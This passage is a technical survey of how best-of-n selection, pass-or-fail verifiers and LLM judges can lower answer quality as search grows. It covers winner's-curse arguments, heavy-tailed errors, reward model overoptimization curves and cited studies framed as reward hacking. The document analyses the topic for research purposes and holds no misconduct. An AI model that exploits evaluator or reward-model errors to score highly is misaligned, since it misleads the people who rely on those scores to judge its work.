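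Measuring a fall from the highest point of the curve tends to overstate it. Even if the true curve were flat, random error would make one of the measured points the highest, and the last point would usually be lower. Yu and colleagues measure their falls this way. They repeated each measurement three times, and their 95% confidence intervals on GSM8K are at most 1.2 points either side, so neither this bias nor sampling error can plausibly explain a fall of nearly eight points. The fall on MATH-500 is probably real too, but it is only three points, or 15 problems, and the interval at n = 512 is one point either side.

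Errors in the answer key can also make accuracy appear to fall. If the official answer is wrong and more search leads the system to the right one, measured accuracy goes down. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, which limits this effect to about two percentage points.

The simplest remedy for most of these issues is a second, independent pool for the same problems. Researchers could choose the peak using the first pool and measure the fall using the second. Without a second pool, it's safer to rely on the part of the curve where n is at most about a tenth of the pool.

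### How the studies compare

The main curves with a stated range of n are these:

| Study | Generator | Evaluator | Task | Largest n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3, 6B | Verifier trained on this generator's answers | GSM8K | 3,200 | Peak near 400, then a fall |
| Lightman and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4 base model | Step-trained verifier, trained on this generator's answers | MATH | 1,860 | No fall reported; 78.2% at the largest n |
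| Brown and colleagues | Llama-3, 8B and 70B | Ready-made reward model | GSM8K and MATH | 10,000 | Plateau from about 100 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 3B | Ready-made reward model | GSM8K | 512 | Peak below 512, then a fall of 7.7 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 3B | Ready-made reward model | MATH-500 | 512 | 3.0 points below the best value |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 3B | Ready-made reward model | BigBench-Hard | 512 | 15.6 points below the best value |
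| Khalaf and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4B | Small reward models trained on a gold model's choices | General instructions | 12,600 | Gold score falls in some runs |

More of the published baselines show a fall in accuracy than a plateau, especially if we count each of Huang and colleagues' generators separately. This count is a poor guide to how common falls are in practice, because the three papers from 2025 and 2026 all propose ways to prevent the fall, and a remedy is easiest to demonstrate where the problem occurs. Yu and colleagues say they chose OASST partly because it was a strong baseline for showing the effect. Brown and colleagues, who studied repeated sampling in general, found a plateau.

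The value of n at which accuracy starts to fall varies between systems. On GSM8K alone, accuracy peaked at n = 400 for one system and somewhere below 512 for another, while a third stayed roughly level up to 10,000. A stronger generator doesn't necessarily prevent the fall. Yu and colleagues' generator was much better at these problems than the GPT-3 model, but its accuracy still fell by nearly eight points.

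Accuracy can fall even when the evaluator is well matched to its task, though a mismatch seems to make the problem worse. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on the same task and generator they used it with, and accuracy still fell. Brown and colleagues used a ready-made reward model, and accuracy only levelled off. The largest fall in the table came from a ready-made reward model on BigBench-Hard, which Yu and colleagues attribute to questions much harder than those it was trained on. But the questions, required format and starting accuracy also differed from GSM8K, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

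Lightman and colleagues tested both of their verifiers on newly released school and competition exams that neither had trained on. With 100 answers per question, the step-trained verifier got 72.9% right, the outcome-trained one 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The outcome-trained verifier did worse than the vote on three of the four exams, including calculus, where it scored 68.9% and the vote scored 80.0%. So unfamiliar questions hurt the outcome-trained verifier's selections much more than the step-trained one's. But Lightman and colleagues report these results only for n = 100, so they don't show whether either verifier's accuracy would have fallen with more samples.

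The recent baselines also use small models, which limits what their results can predict. Yu and colleagues' generator has 3 billion parameters, Khalaf and colleagues' has 1.4 billion, and their reward models score answers without first writing out any reasoning. A verifier that works through a solution before scoring it might reject many of the long, confident wrong answers that OASST rated highly. But it could also make rare errors of its own that a test with a few hundred samples might miss.

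## Why can choosing the top score make answers worse?

Choosing the top score makes answers worse when the generator's highest-scoring answers are worse than the ones just below them. If every answer the generator might write were ranked by score, best-of-n with a small n would usually return one from the upper part of the ranking, and a larger n would return one closer to the top. As n grows without limit, the average quality of the chosen answer approaches the average quality of the top-scoring answers. If a smaller n gives a higher average than that, quality must eventually fall as n grows.

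Mistakes lower in the ranking matter less as n grows. An evaluator can therefore rank almost all answers correctly and still make a large search fail.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator made an error in its favour. The highest of many scores usually reflects both. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to pay more than the item is worth. Even when bidders' estimates are right on average, the winner's is usually too high, because high estimates lead to winning bids.

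If the errors follow a bell curve, as in the earlier invented example, quality keeps rising with more samples, but ever more slowly. When n is large, the highest of n independent draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before.

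### Light and heavy tails

Whether quality keeps rising depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is a property of the *tail* of the error distribution. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error. An answer that scores 10 could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or a quality of 0 and an error of 10.

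If the errors follow the same bell curve, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because one extreme value is far rarer than two moderate ones. If the probability of an error instead falls with the cube of its size, an ordinary answer with an error of 10 is about 34,000 times as likely as the even split, so an extremely high score probably comes from a very large error.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Bell curves are light-tailed, and exponential distributions are the boundary case. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as e^(−x), the winner's quality in this example levels off at one standard deviation above average, however large n becomes.

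The earlier rule that independent noise can't lower quality doesn't extend to heavy-tailed noise. Gao and colleagues prove the rule only for bell-curve noise and, approximately, for noise confined to a narrow range. Reinforcement learning can also exploit heavy-tailed errors during training, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model, according to a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that Khalaf and colleagues cite.

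A few very large errors have much the same effect as a heavy tail. Take the earlier invented system, in which quality averages 50, and add a huge error to the score of one answer in 1,000. Suppose these errors also vary so much that quality plays no part in which of the affected answers ranks first. The average quality of the chosen answer is then:

| Answers drawn (n) | Bell-curve noise only | With rare huge errors |
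|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 59 |
| 100 | 65 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 73 | 50 |

Quality falls back to 50, the average for a single random answer, but no further, because the huge errors affect good and bad answers alike. Best-of-n can do worse than a random answer only if the evaluator overrates bad answers in particular.

### A rare wrong answer that beats everything

Suppose 20% of a generator's answers to a problem are correct. Another 0.2% are wrong but score higher than all the others, and the remaining 79.8% are wrong and score below every correct answer. Best-of-n succeeds if the n answers include at least one correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones.

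The chance that a batch contains none of the rare ones is 0.998^n. This includes batches made up entirely of low-scoring wrong answers, which have a probability of 0.798^n, so:

accuracy = 0.998^n − 0.798^n

Accuracy is 20% with one sample, peaks at about 95% near 21 samples, and falls to about 45% at 400 and 14% at 1,000. Beyond about 800 samples, the system would be more accurate if it returned its first answer without checking it.

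An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem, because this verifier scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one 99.75% of the time.

The share of rare wrong answers affects the peak and the fall very differently. If the generator is still right 20% of the time, the results are:

| Share of rare wrong answers | n at the peak | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy at n = 400 | n at which accuracy is back to 20% |
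|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 74% | Under 0.1% | 80 |
| 0.2% | 21 | 95% | 45% | 800 |
| 0.02% | 31 | 99% | 92% | 8,000 |
| 0.002% | 42 | 99.9% | 99% | 80,000 |

Making the bad answers ten times rarer moves the peak by only about ten samples. By the peak, almost every batch contains a correct answer, so further samples mainly raise the chance of including a bad one. But accuracy then falls ten times more slowly. In the last row, it drops by less than one point between n = 42 and n = 400, which would be indistinguishable from a plateau on a benchmark with a few hundred problems.

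Accuracy peaks at a much larger n on hard problems. If the generator is right 1% of the time and 0.02% of its answers are the rare kind of wrong answer, accuracy peaks at about 91% near n = 390. If the generator is right 20% of the time and the share of rare wrong answers is the same, accuracy has already fallen from 99% to 92% by n = 390.

This may help explain why accuracy in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment peaked as late as 400 samples, even though their generator solved about 21% of problems per attempt. If every problem had a 20% success rate, the rare share would have to be below 1 in 10^39 for accuracy to peak that late. But a benchmark includes both easy and hard problems, and gains on the hard ones can outweigh losses on the easy ones until the number of samples is large.

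### Measuring how far selection moves the answers

Researchers often plot quality against the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* instead of n. It measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the generator normally writes. For each answer, take the probability that best-of-n returns it, divide by the probability that the generator writes it, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers that best-of-n returns. The usual formula is:

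KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. The probability density of the best answer's position is therefore n × u^(n−1). The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the density is log n − (n − 1)/n.

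The formula is exact only if no two answers ever tie and each possible answer has a negligible probability. It is usually close enough for long answers. But if a generator writes only "yes" or "no", each half the time, the formula gives a divergence of 3.6 at n = 100, while even a system that always chooses "yes" has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7.

### The gold reward model experiments

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this kind in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the comparisons.

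When best-of-n used these smaller models, the average gold score of the chosen answers closely followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α and β are fitted constants, and the score is 0 at n = 1. The curve rises almost in a straight line at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to 0 at twice that distance. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

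The researchers chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well. That is a fairer test than most fitted curves get, but d only rises from about 2.4 to 3.2 over that range, because the square root of a logarithm grows very slowly.

The fitted curve falls much more gently than the curve in the example with rare wrong answers. If it peaked at n = 100, it wouldn't return to its starting level until n was about 5 million. This may be because the fitted curve averages over many instructions, each with its own errors.

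Results for individual instructions were erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the top-scoring answer at n = 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a passage about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, the expected answer, which shows that its scores are only a proxy for human judgement.

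Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for the effect of data. A larger generator started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

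They suggest that α partly reflects ordinary noise, while β mostly reflects answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is a plausible reading of the curve, but the experiments didn't test it separately.

### What later work added

The initial rise in proportion to d now has a theoretical explanation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain from selection obeys:

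gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is proportional to d and is essentially the √(2 log n) rule for the highest of n draws, since K is close to log n when n is large.

M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, under these assumptions, provide no information about any others. More data therefore raises the limit very slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 37%.

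Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, drawing 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The best gold score across all n rose roughly in line with √(log M), which gives a rule for the effect of data that Gao and colleagues lacked. The exact form is less certain. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation with noise-free labels and log M explained 99.0%, while with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. Tests on the larger models with noise-free labels favoured √(log M). M and √M fitted poorly throughout.

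This theory explains why the gains shrink and level off, but not why quality falls. In the proof that the limit is nearly reachable, the evaluator scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. Choosing the answer with the highest such score can't lower expected quality. Expected quality can therefore fall only if the reward model uses its data less well than this evaluator does, as real reward models do.

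The pattern also appears when developers train a model instead of selecting from its answers. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality there meant how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. So the shape isn't limited to one set of GPT-3 reward models, though some measured best-of-n curves level off instead of falling.

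### What the average error guarantees

Reward models are usually accurate on average over the generator's answers, but they may still be inaccurate on the answers they score highest. Huang and colleagues work out what average accuracy can guarantee. They compare best-of-n with some better way of answering, and call the difference in expected true quality the *regret*. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the generator's answers, and R the largest possible reward.

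The better way is harder to match when the generator rarely writes similar answers. Huang and colleagues measure this with a number, C. For each answer, they divide the better way's probability of giving it by the generator's, then average this ratio over the better way's answers. If the better way always gives one particular answer that the generator writes 1% of the time, C is 100.

They prove that once n is somewhat larger than C, the regret is at most a constant times:

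R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √n × ε

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises with n. Best-of-n can only return an answer in the batch, so it returns each answer at most n times as often as the generator writes it. The evaluator's mean squared error on the chosen answers is therefore at most n × ε², so its average error is at most √n × ε.

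With the best choice of n, the sum is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the regret grows like √n × ε, and show that for every n, some problem has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3). The best guarantee any method could offer is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01, these two bounds are about 0.05 and 0.01, before constants.

Best-of-n achieves the better rate if n is well chosen and a stricter condition holds. The better way must never make an answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the generator does.

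These worst-case results show that answer quality can fall even when the average error is small, because the errors may be concentrated in rare answers that a large batch will include. They don't establish that a given reward model has such errors.

### When the curve has a peak

Khalaf and colleagues approach the problem through the ranking. Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at position u. The expected quality of best-of-n is then the average of q(u) weighted by n × u^(n−1), and at a peak n satisfies:

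∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only above u = e^(−1/n), which is approximately the top 1/n of the ranking. Increasing n slightly therefore makes those answers more likely to win and all the others less likely. At n = 100, for example, another sample shifts weight towards roughly the top 1% of answers. This raises average quality if the answers that gain weight are better, on a weighted average, than the answers that lose it. Average quality peaks at the n where the two weighted averages are equal.

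Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows four outcomes as n grows: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The first outcome means that a fall is not inevitable, although they call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

The earlier counterexample showed that the theorem is too broad. It holds if q(u) itself changes direction at most once from the bottom to the top of the ranking. The example with 0.2% rare wrong answers meets this condition because quality is low for most of the ranking, high just below the top, and low again at the top.

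### Judging by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that expected reward is often the wrong measure. When people compare two answers, their choice shows which one they prefer, but not how many points each deserves. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score changes it without changing which answer best-of-n chooses.

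They instead measure the *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the generator, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error in the same way, by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers, with a disagreement about a tie counting as half. If this pairwise error is δ, the shortfall in win rate against a better way of answering is at most a constant times:

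n × δ × log(1/δ) + E(M), where M = n/log(1/δ)

E(M) is the part of the better way's probability that exceeds M times the generator's probability. If the better way always gives an answer that the generator writes 1% of the time, E(M) falls steadily to zero at M = 100.

Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound that applies to every method that samples answers and scores them. It matches the guarantee for best-of-n up to a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible when measured by win rate. This doesn't conflict with Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that best-of-n is inferior in general, because their lower bound relies on rare answers with very high rewards. Such answers can change the expected reward a great deal but hardly affect the win rate.

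Which measure is better depends on how much harm a bad answer does. If a system's answers are slightly better than the generator's 99 times out of 100 and disastrous the other time, its win rate could be close to 99% even if the disasters outweigh all the small improvements. Sriraman and Block show that a low pairwise error gives no guarantee about expected reward either.

Measuring by win rate doesn't remove the danger of a large n, because the term n × δ × log(1/δ) keeps growing as n increases. For questions with right and wrong answers, the win rate is 50% plus half the improvement in accuracy over a single random answer, so it peaks at the same n as accuracy. In the example with 0.2% rare wrong answers, the win rate reaches about 88% at n = 21 and falls to 47% at n = 1,000.

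## What happens when the verifier only accepts or rejects?

A system with a pass-or-fail verifier can draw answers one at a time and return the first that passes. With this method, allowing more tries never lowers accuracy on any single task, because the system stops at the first accepted answer instead of looking for a higher score. But a false positive also stops the search, which limits the accuracy that more tries can reach.

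### The ceiling on a single task

Suppose the generator gives a correct answer with probability p on each try. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t, its *true-positive rate*, and a wrong answer with probability f, its *false-positive rate*. A try therefore returns a correct answer with probability pt and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise, the verifier rejects the answer and the system tries again.

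To return a correct answer on try k, the system must fail k − 1 times and then draw a correct answer that passes. Adding up these chances over N tries gives:

accuracy = pt/(pt + (1 − p)f) × (1 − (1 − pt − (1 − p)f)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer is accepted within N tries, which rises towards 1 as N grows. The formula assumes that tries are independent and that p, t and f stay the same. Iyengar proves that it also holds for a system that draws all N answers and returns one of the accepted answers at random.

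Take p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Accuracy is 9% with one try, 51% with ten and 66% with thirty, and the ceiling is 67%. The ceiling is easiest to see as odds:

correct : wrong = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Here that is 1/9 × 18, or two correct answers for every wrong one. Halving f doubles the odds and raises the ceiling to 80%, while raising t to 1 raises it only to 69%. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% and a low t only makes the search longer.

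In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) calculate how many tries this procedure takes and how much it helps. With no limit on tries, the system needs 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) tries on average, or 7.4 in the example. Their formula for the remaining shortfall implies that the eventual gain over a single unchecked answer is proportional to t − f. A verifier that accepts wrong and correct answers at the same rate therefore adds nothing, however many tries the system makes.

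With only one try, checking lowers accuracy, from 10% to 9% in the example, because the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct answers and the system cannot try again. Iyengar found a much larger loss in data from a software-engineering agent. Discarding code changes that a learned verifier scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%.

A short search also reveals little about where the ceiling is. With three tries, our example verifier gives an accuracy of 23.5%, and a verifier with the same t but no false positives gives 24.6%. With thirty tries, the figures are 66% and 94%.

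### How a cost for wrong answers creates a peak

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, but a program with a hidden bug may be worse than no program. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a false positive scores −c. Each try then scores pt − c(1 − p)f on average.

On a single task this value is the same for every try, so there is still no peak at an intermediate number of tries. The system should either keep trying until something passes or not start at all. In the example, the value is positive as long as c is below 2.

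A peak appears when the system faces both easy and hard tasks and can't tell which is which. Let half the tasks be easy (p = 0.5) and half hard (p = 0.001), with the same t and f as before and c = 1:

| Limit on tries (N) | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 3.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 43.9% | 11.7% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 47.7% | 22.6% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 48.2% | 48.1% | 0.00 |
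| 100 | 48.2% | 51.5% | −0.03 |

The share of tasks answered correctly never falls as the number of tries grows. The reward peaks at four tries because by then the system has returned an answer on 92% of the easy tasks but only 19% of the hard ones. Later acceptances come mostly from the hard tasks, where almost every accepted answer is wrong. An answer accepted on the first try is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 55% for one accepted on the fifth.

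The same shift affects training data when developers keep the answers that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that a larger sampling budget doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer to a given problem is wrong. But it makes the model more likely to produce at least one passing answer to a problem it can barely solve, and passing answers to those problems are the most likely to be wrong.

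### Weak models and incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling on two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same tasks as the ground truth. After they removed tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests, 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP tasks remained, and the verifier had no false negatives.

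For example, one task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also converted every number to an integer. The function passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed the larger suite, which included decimals.

Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. The researchers estimated that many weaker models, even with unlimited tries, would be less accurate than GPT-4o was on a single try. These estimates may be too high for the weakest models. Some of them produced no passing program on certain tasks, one even after 1,000 samples, and the main estimates leave out those tasks, which are probably among the hardest.

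Poor tests for some of the benchmark tasks cause much of the problem. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, over 10% of the passing programs were wrong. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in ways the tests didn't check, such as following instructions about variable names and comments.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized false positives. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and computed the average reward for each limit on the number of tries. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. These limits are so low that reusing one pool of 200 programs should have little effect on them.

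For the Code Llama and Command models, the best limit on tries was much higher at low costs, because the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose only slowly with more tries. The researchers couldn't explain why these models differed from the others.

They also fitted a model with two levels of difficulty, like the example above. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Each try succeeds 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, the best limit is three tries at a cost of 0.7, two at 1 and one at 2. Below a cost of about 0.6, it is worth continuing to try even the hard tasks, and the peak disappears.

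### From unit tests to learned verifiers

The formula doesn't depend on how the verifier works, so a learned verifier that only accepts or rejects has a ceiling too, just as unit tests do. A mix of easy and hard tasks also affects it in the same way. The error rates measured for unit tests don't carry over to learned verifiers, and error rates can change even when the verifier stays the same.

On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These figures are f, the chance that a wrong program passes. Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models produce more false positives, measured the chance that a passing program is wrong, so both findings can be true. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, these values of f give ceilings of 88% and 97%. The strong model's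 mistakes are harder to detect, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

Reward models show a similar effect, but they have a remedy that unit tests lack. Iyengar turned 19 reward models into accept-or-reject verifiers by setting a minimum score. When the minimum was the same for all answers, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. He then adjusted the minimum for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. After that, only nine of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce.

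On hard tasks, f has to be very low. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks when a verifier confirms each success. On the hardest set, using a related model's past results to decide which task to try next raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The gain persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. The odds formula shows why. If the generator is right 1% of the time, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones has a ceiling of only 17%. Most of the learned reward models that Bae tested on hard problems could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones.

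An average f can also mislead, because verifiers make more mistakes on some tasks than on others. In the first example, f was 5% on every task and the ceiling was 67%. Suppose instead that f is 50% on a tenth of the tasks and zero on the rest. The average f is still 5%, but the average ceiling is 92%, because the errors affect only a tenth of the tasks. Iyengar found a similar pattern in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Its public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few.

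With a learned verifier's scores, the system can also choose the highest-scoring answer, but this removes the guarantee that accuracy never falls. Choosing by score can still work better. Iyengar compared accepting answers based on language-model judges' verdicts with choosing the answer scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing by Weaver's score gave 86–93% accuracy, and using the judges gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's score gave about 43%, while a single judge call per answer gave 46–49%.

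### Why asking again doesn't remove consistent errors

A language-model judge may give different verdicts for the same answer, so developers can call it several times and take the majority verdict. This works well if the errors are independent. Suppose each call is wrong 10% of the time and 10% of the sampled answers are correct (p = 0.1). Search can then reach at most 50% accuracy with one call per answer, and about 99% with a majority of nine calls.

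But some wrong answers are convincing on every reading. Iyengar gives each answer its own probability q of being accepted. As the number of calls grows, the majority vote accepts any answer with q above one half and rejects any answer with q below it. Repeated calls therefore remove the variation in verdicts on each answer, but a wrong answer that the judge usually accepts will still be accepted.

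Repeated calls to the judge can therefore lower the ceiling. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of the wrong answers each have a 0.75 probability of being accepted on any call, and the other 40% each have a 0.05 probability. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, repeated calls don't change t, the share of correct answers accepted. When 40% of candidate answers are correct (p = 0.4), the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

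Repeated calls lower the ceiling only when they multiply f by a larger factor than t. If each call instead accepts each correct answer with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many calls accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though f rises too.

Iyengar tested this on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with each call going to one of eight language-model judges at random. The effect of using nine calls instead of one was very different on the two benchmarks:

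| Benchmark | Change in f | Change in t | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Up 5% | Up 3% | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points |
| GPQA | Down 25% | Up 7% | +1.2 points with 4 answers, +4.8 with 64 |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more calls mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, the judges' errors were less consistent, but their error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Assuming the same error rates on every question would have predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 answers, about twice the real gain.

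Calls to a judge also use compute that could generate more answers. When a call used as much compute as an answer, always using nine calls did worse than always using one on both benchmarks, even though extra calls helped on GPQA. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the error rates and their consistency from a small set of tasks with known answers, then chooses how many answers to generate and calls to make. Across his allocation tests, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in some setting.

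Using different judges helps only as far as their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges out of five open models and two prompts, and had them pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = n/(1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

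For ten judges this gives about 3.5. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a stronger effect, as its title indicates, and finds that the best single judge did better than the panel.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each of which was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones but was less accurate. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three.

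### Random flips and a check on format

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, damaged one verifier in controlled ways. A small language model with about a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. An exact grader then chose among them, either intact, with some of its verdicts flipped at random, or replaced by a check that the answer was in the required format:

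| Verifier | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 20.9% |
| Exact grader | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Format only | 21.3% |

The accept-reject formula accounts for most of this. If all the questions were equally hard, it would predict about 70% accuracy with 10% flips and 38% accuracy with 30% flips. The actual figures are lower because difficulty varies, and every accepted answer is wrong on questions the model never solves.

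Flipping half the verdicts did the same damage as checking only the format, because both make the verifier about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a correct one. When the system uses a single verdict per answer, only t and f matter, not whether the errors have a pattern.

The pattern of a verifier's errors matters once a system averages over verdicts. Hou's flips were random from one answer to the next, but a given answer always got the same verdict, so rerunning the verifier on it would have changed nothing. Training does average over verdicts, because it combines them across thousands of different answers. When Hou used the verifiers as the reward for reinforcement learning, two runs with 10% flips kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that the exact grader produced. Choosing among 32 answers with the same flips kept only 57% of the possible gain. Two runs with the format check as the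 reward kept 30% and 16%, and in the run the paper describes, the model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time.

Only one training run used the exact grader, so the training percentages are rough. The artificial faults also leave out the usual problem with learned verifiers, whose errors tend to cluster on similar answers. Training on a learned verifier's verdicts may therefore resemble training with the format check more than training with the random flips.

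## Does step-by-step search over reasoning behave like Go or like best-of-n?

Step-by-step search over reasoning builds a tree, as a Go program does, but in most experiments it fails more like best-of-n. The rules of Go decide the result of a finished game, whereas the learned model that scores each step of a mathematical solution usually scores the finished solution too. Step-by-step search can also discard a correct solution before the language model finishes writing it, which best-of-n never does.

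### Beams and trees of reasoning steps

The simplest method is *beam search*. A language model writes K candidates for the first step of a solution, each usually a line or a paragraph long. A learned scorer rates them, the search keeps the best b, and the model writes K/b continuations of each. This repeats until all b solutions are finished. With b = 8 and K = 64, the search discards 56 partial solutions at every step and never returns to them.

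Two kinds of scorer are common. An *outcome value model* estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right final answer. A *process reward model*, or PRM, such as Lightman and colleagues' step-trained verifier, estimates whether a step is correct.

MCTS can return to a neglected branch, because all the branches stay in the tree. When it is applied to reasoning, steps replace moves, and a value network scores partial solutions instead of board positions. But the argument that unlimited visits lead to perfect play in Go no longer works, because the rules of Go list every legal move, whereas a reasoning tree contains only the steps the model happened to write. More importantly, the search usually can't check whether a finished solution is right. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) argue in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* that the best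 search method therefore depends on how good the PRM is.

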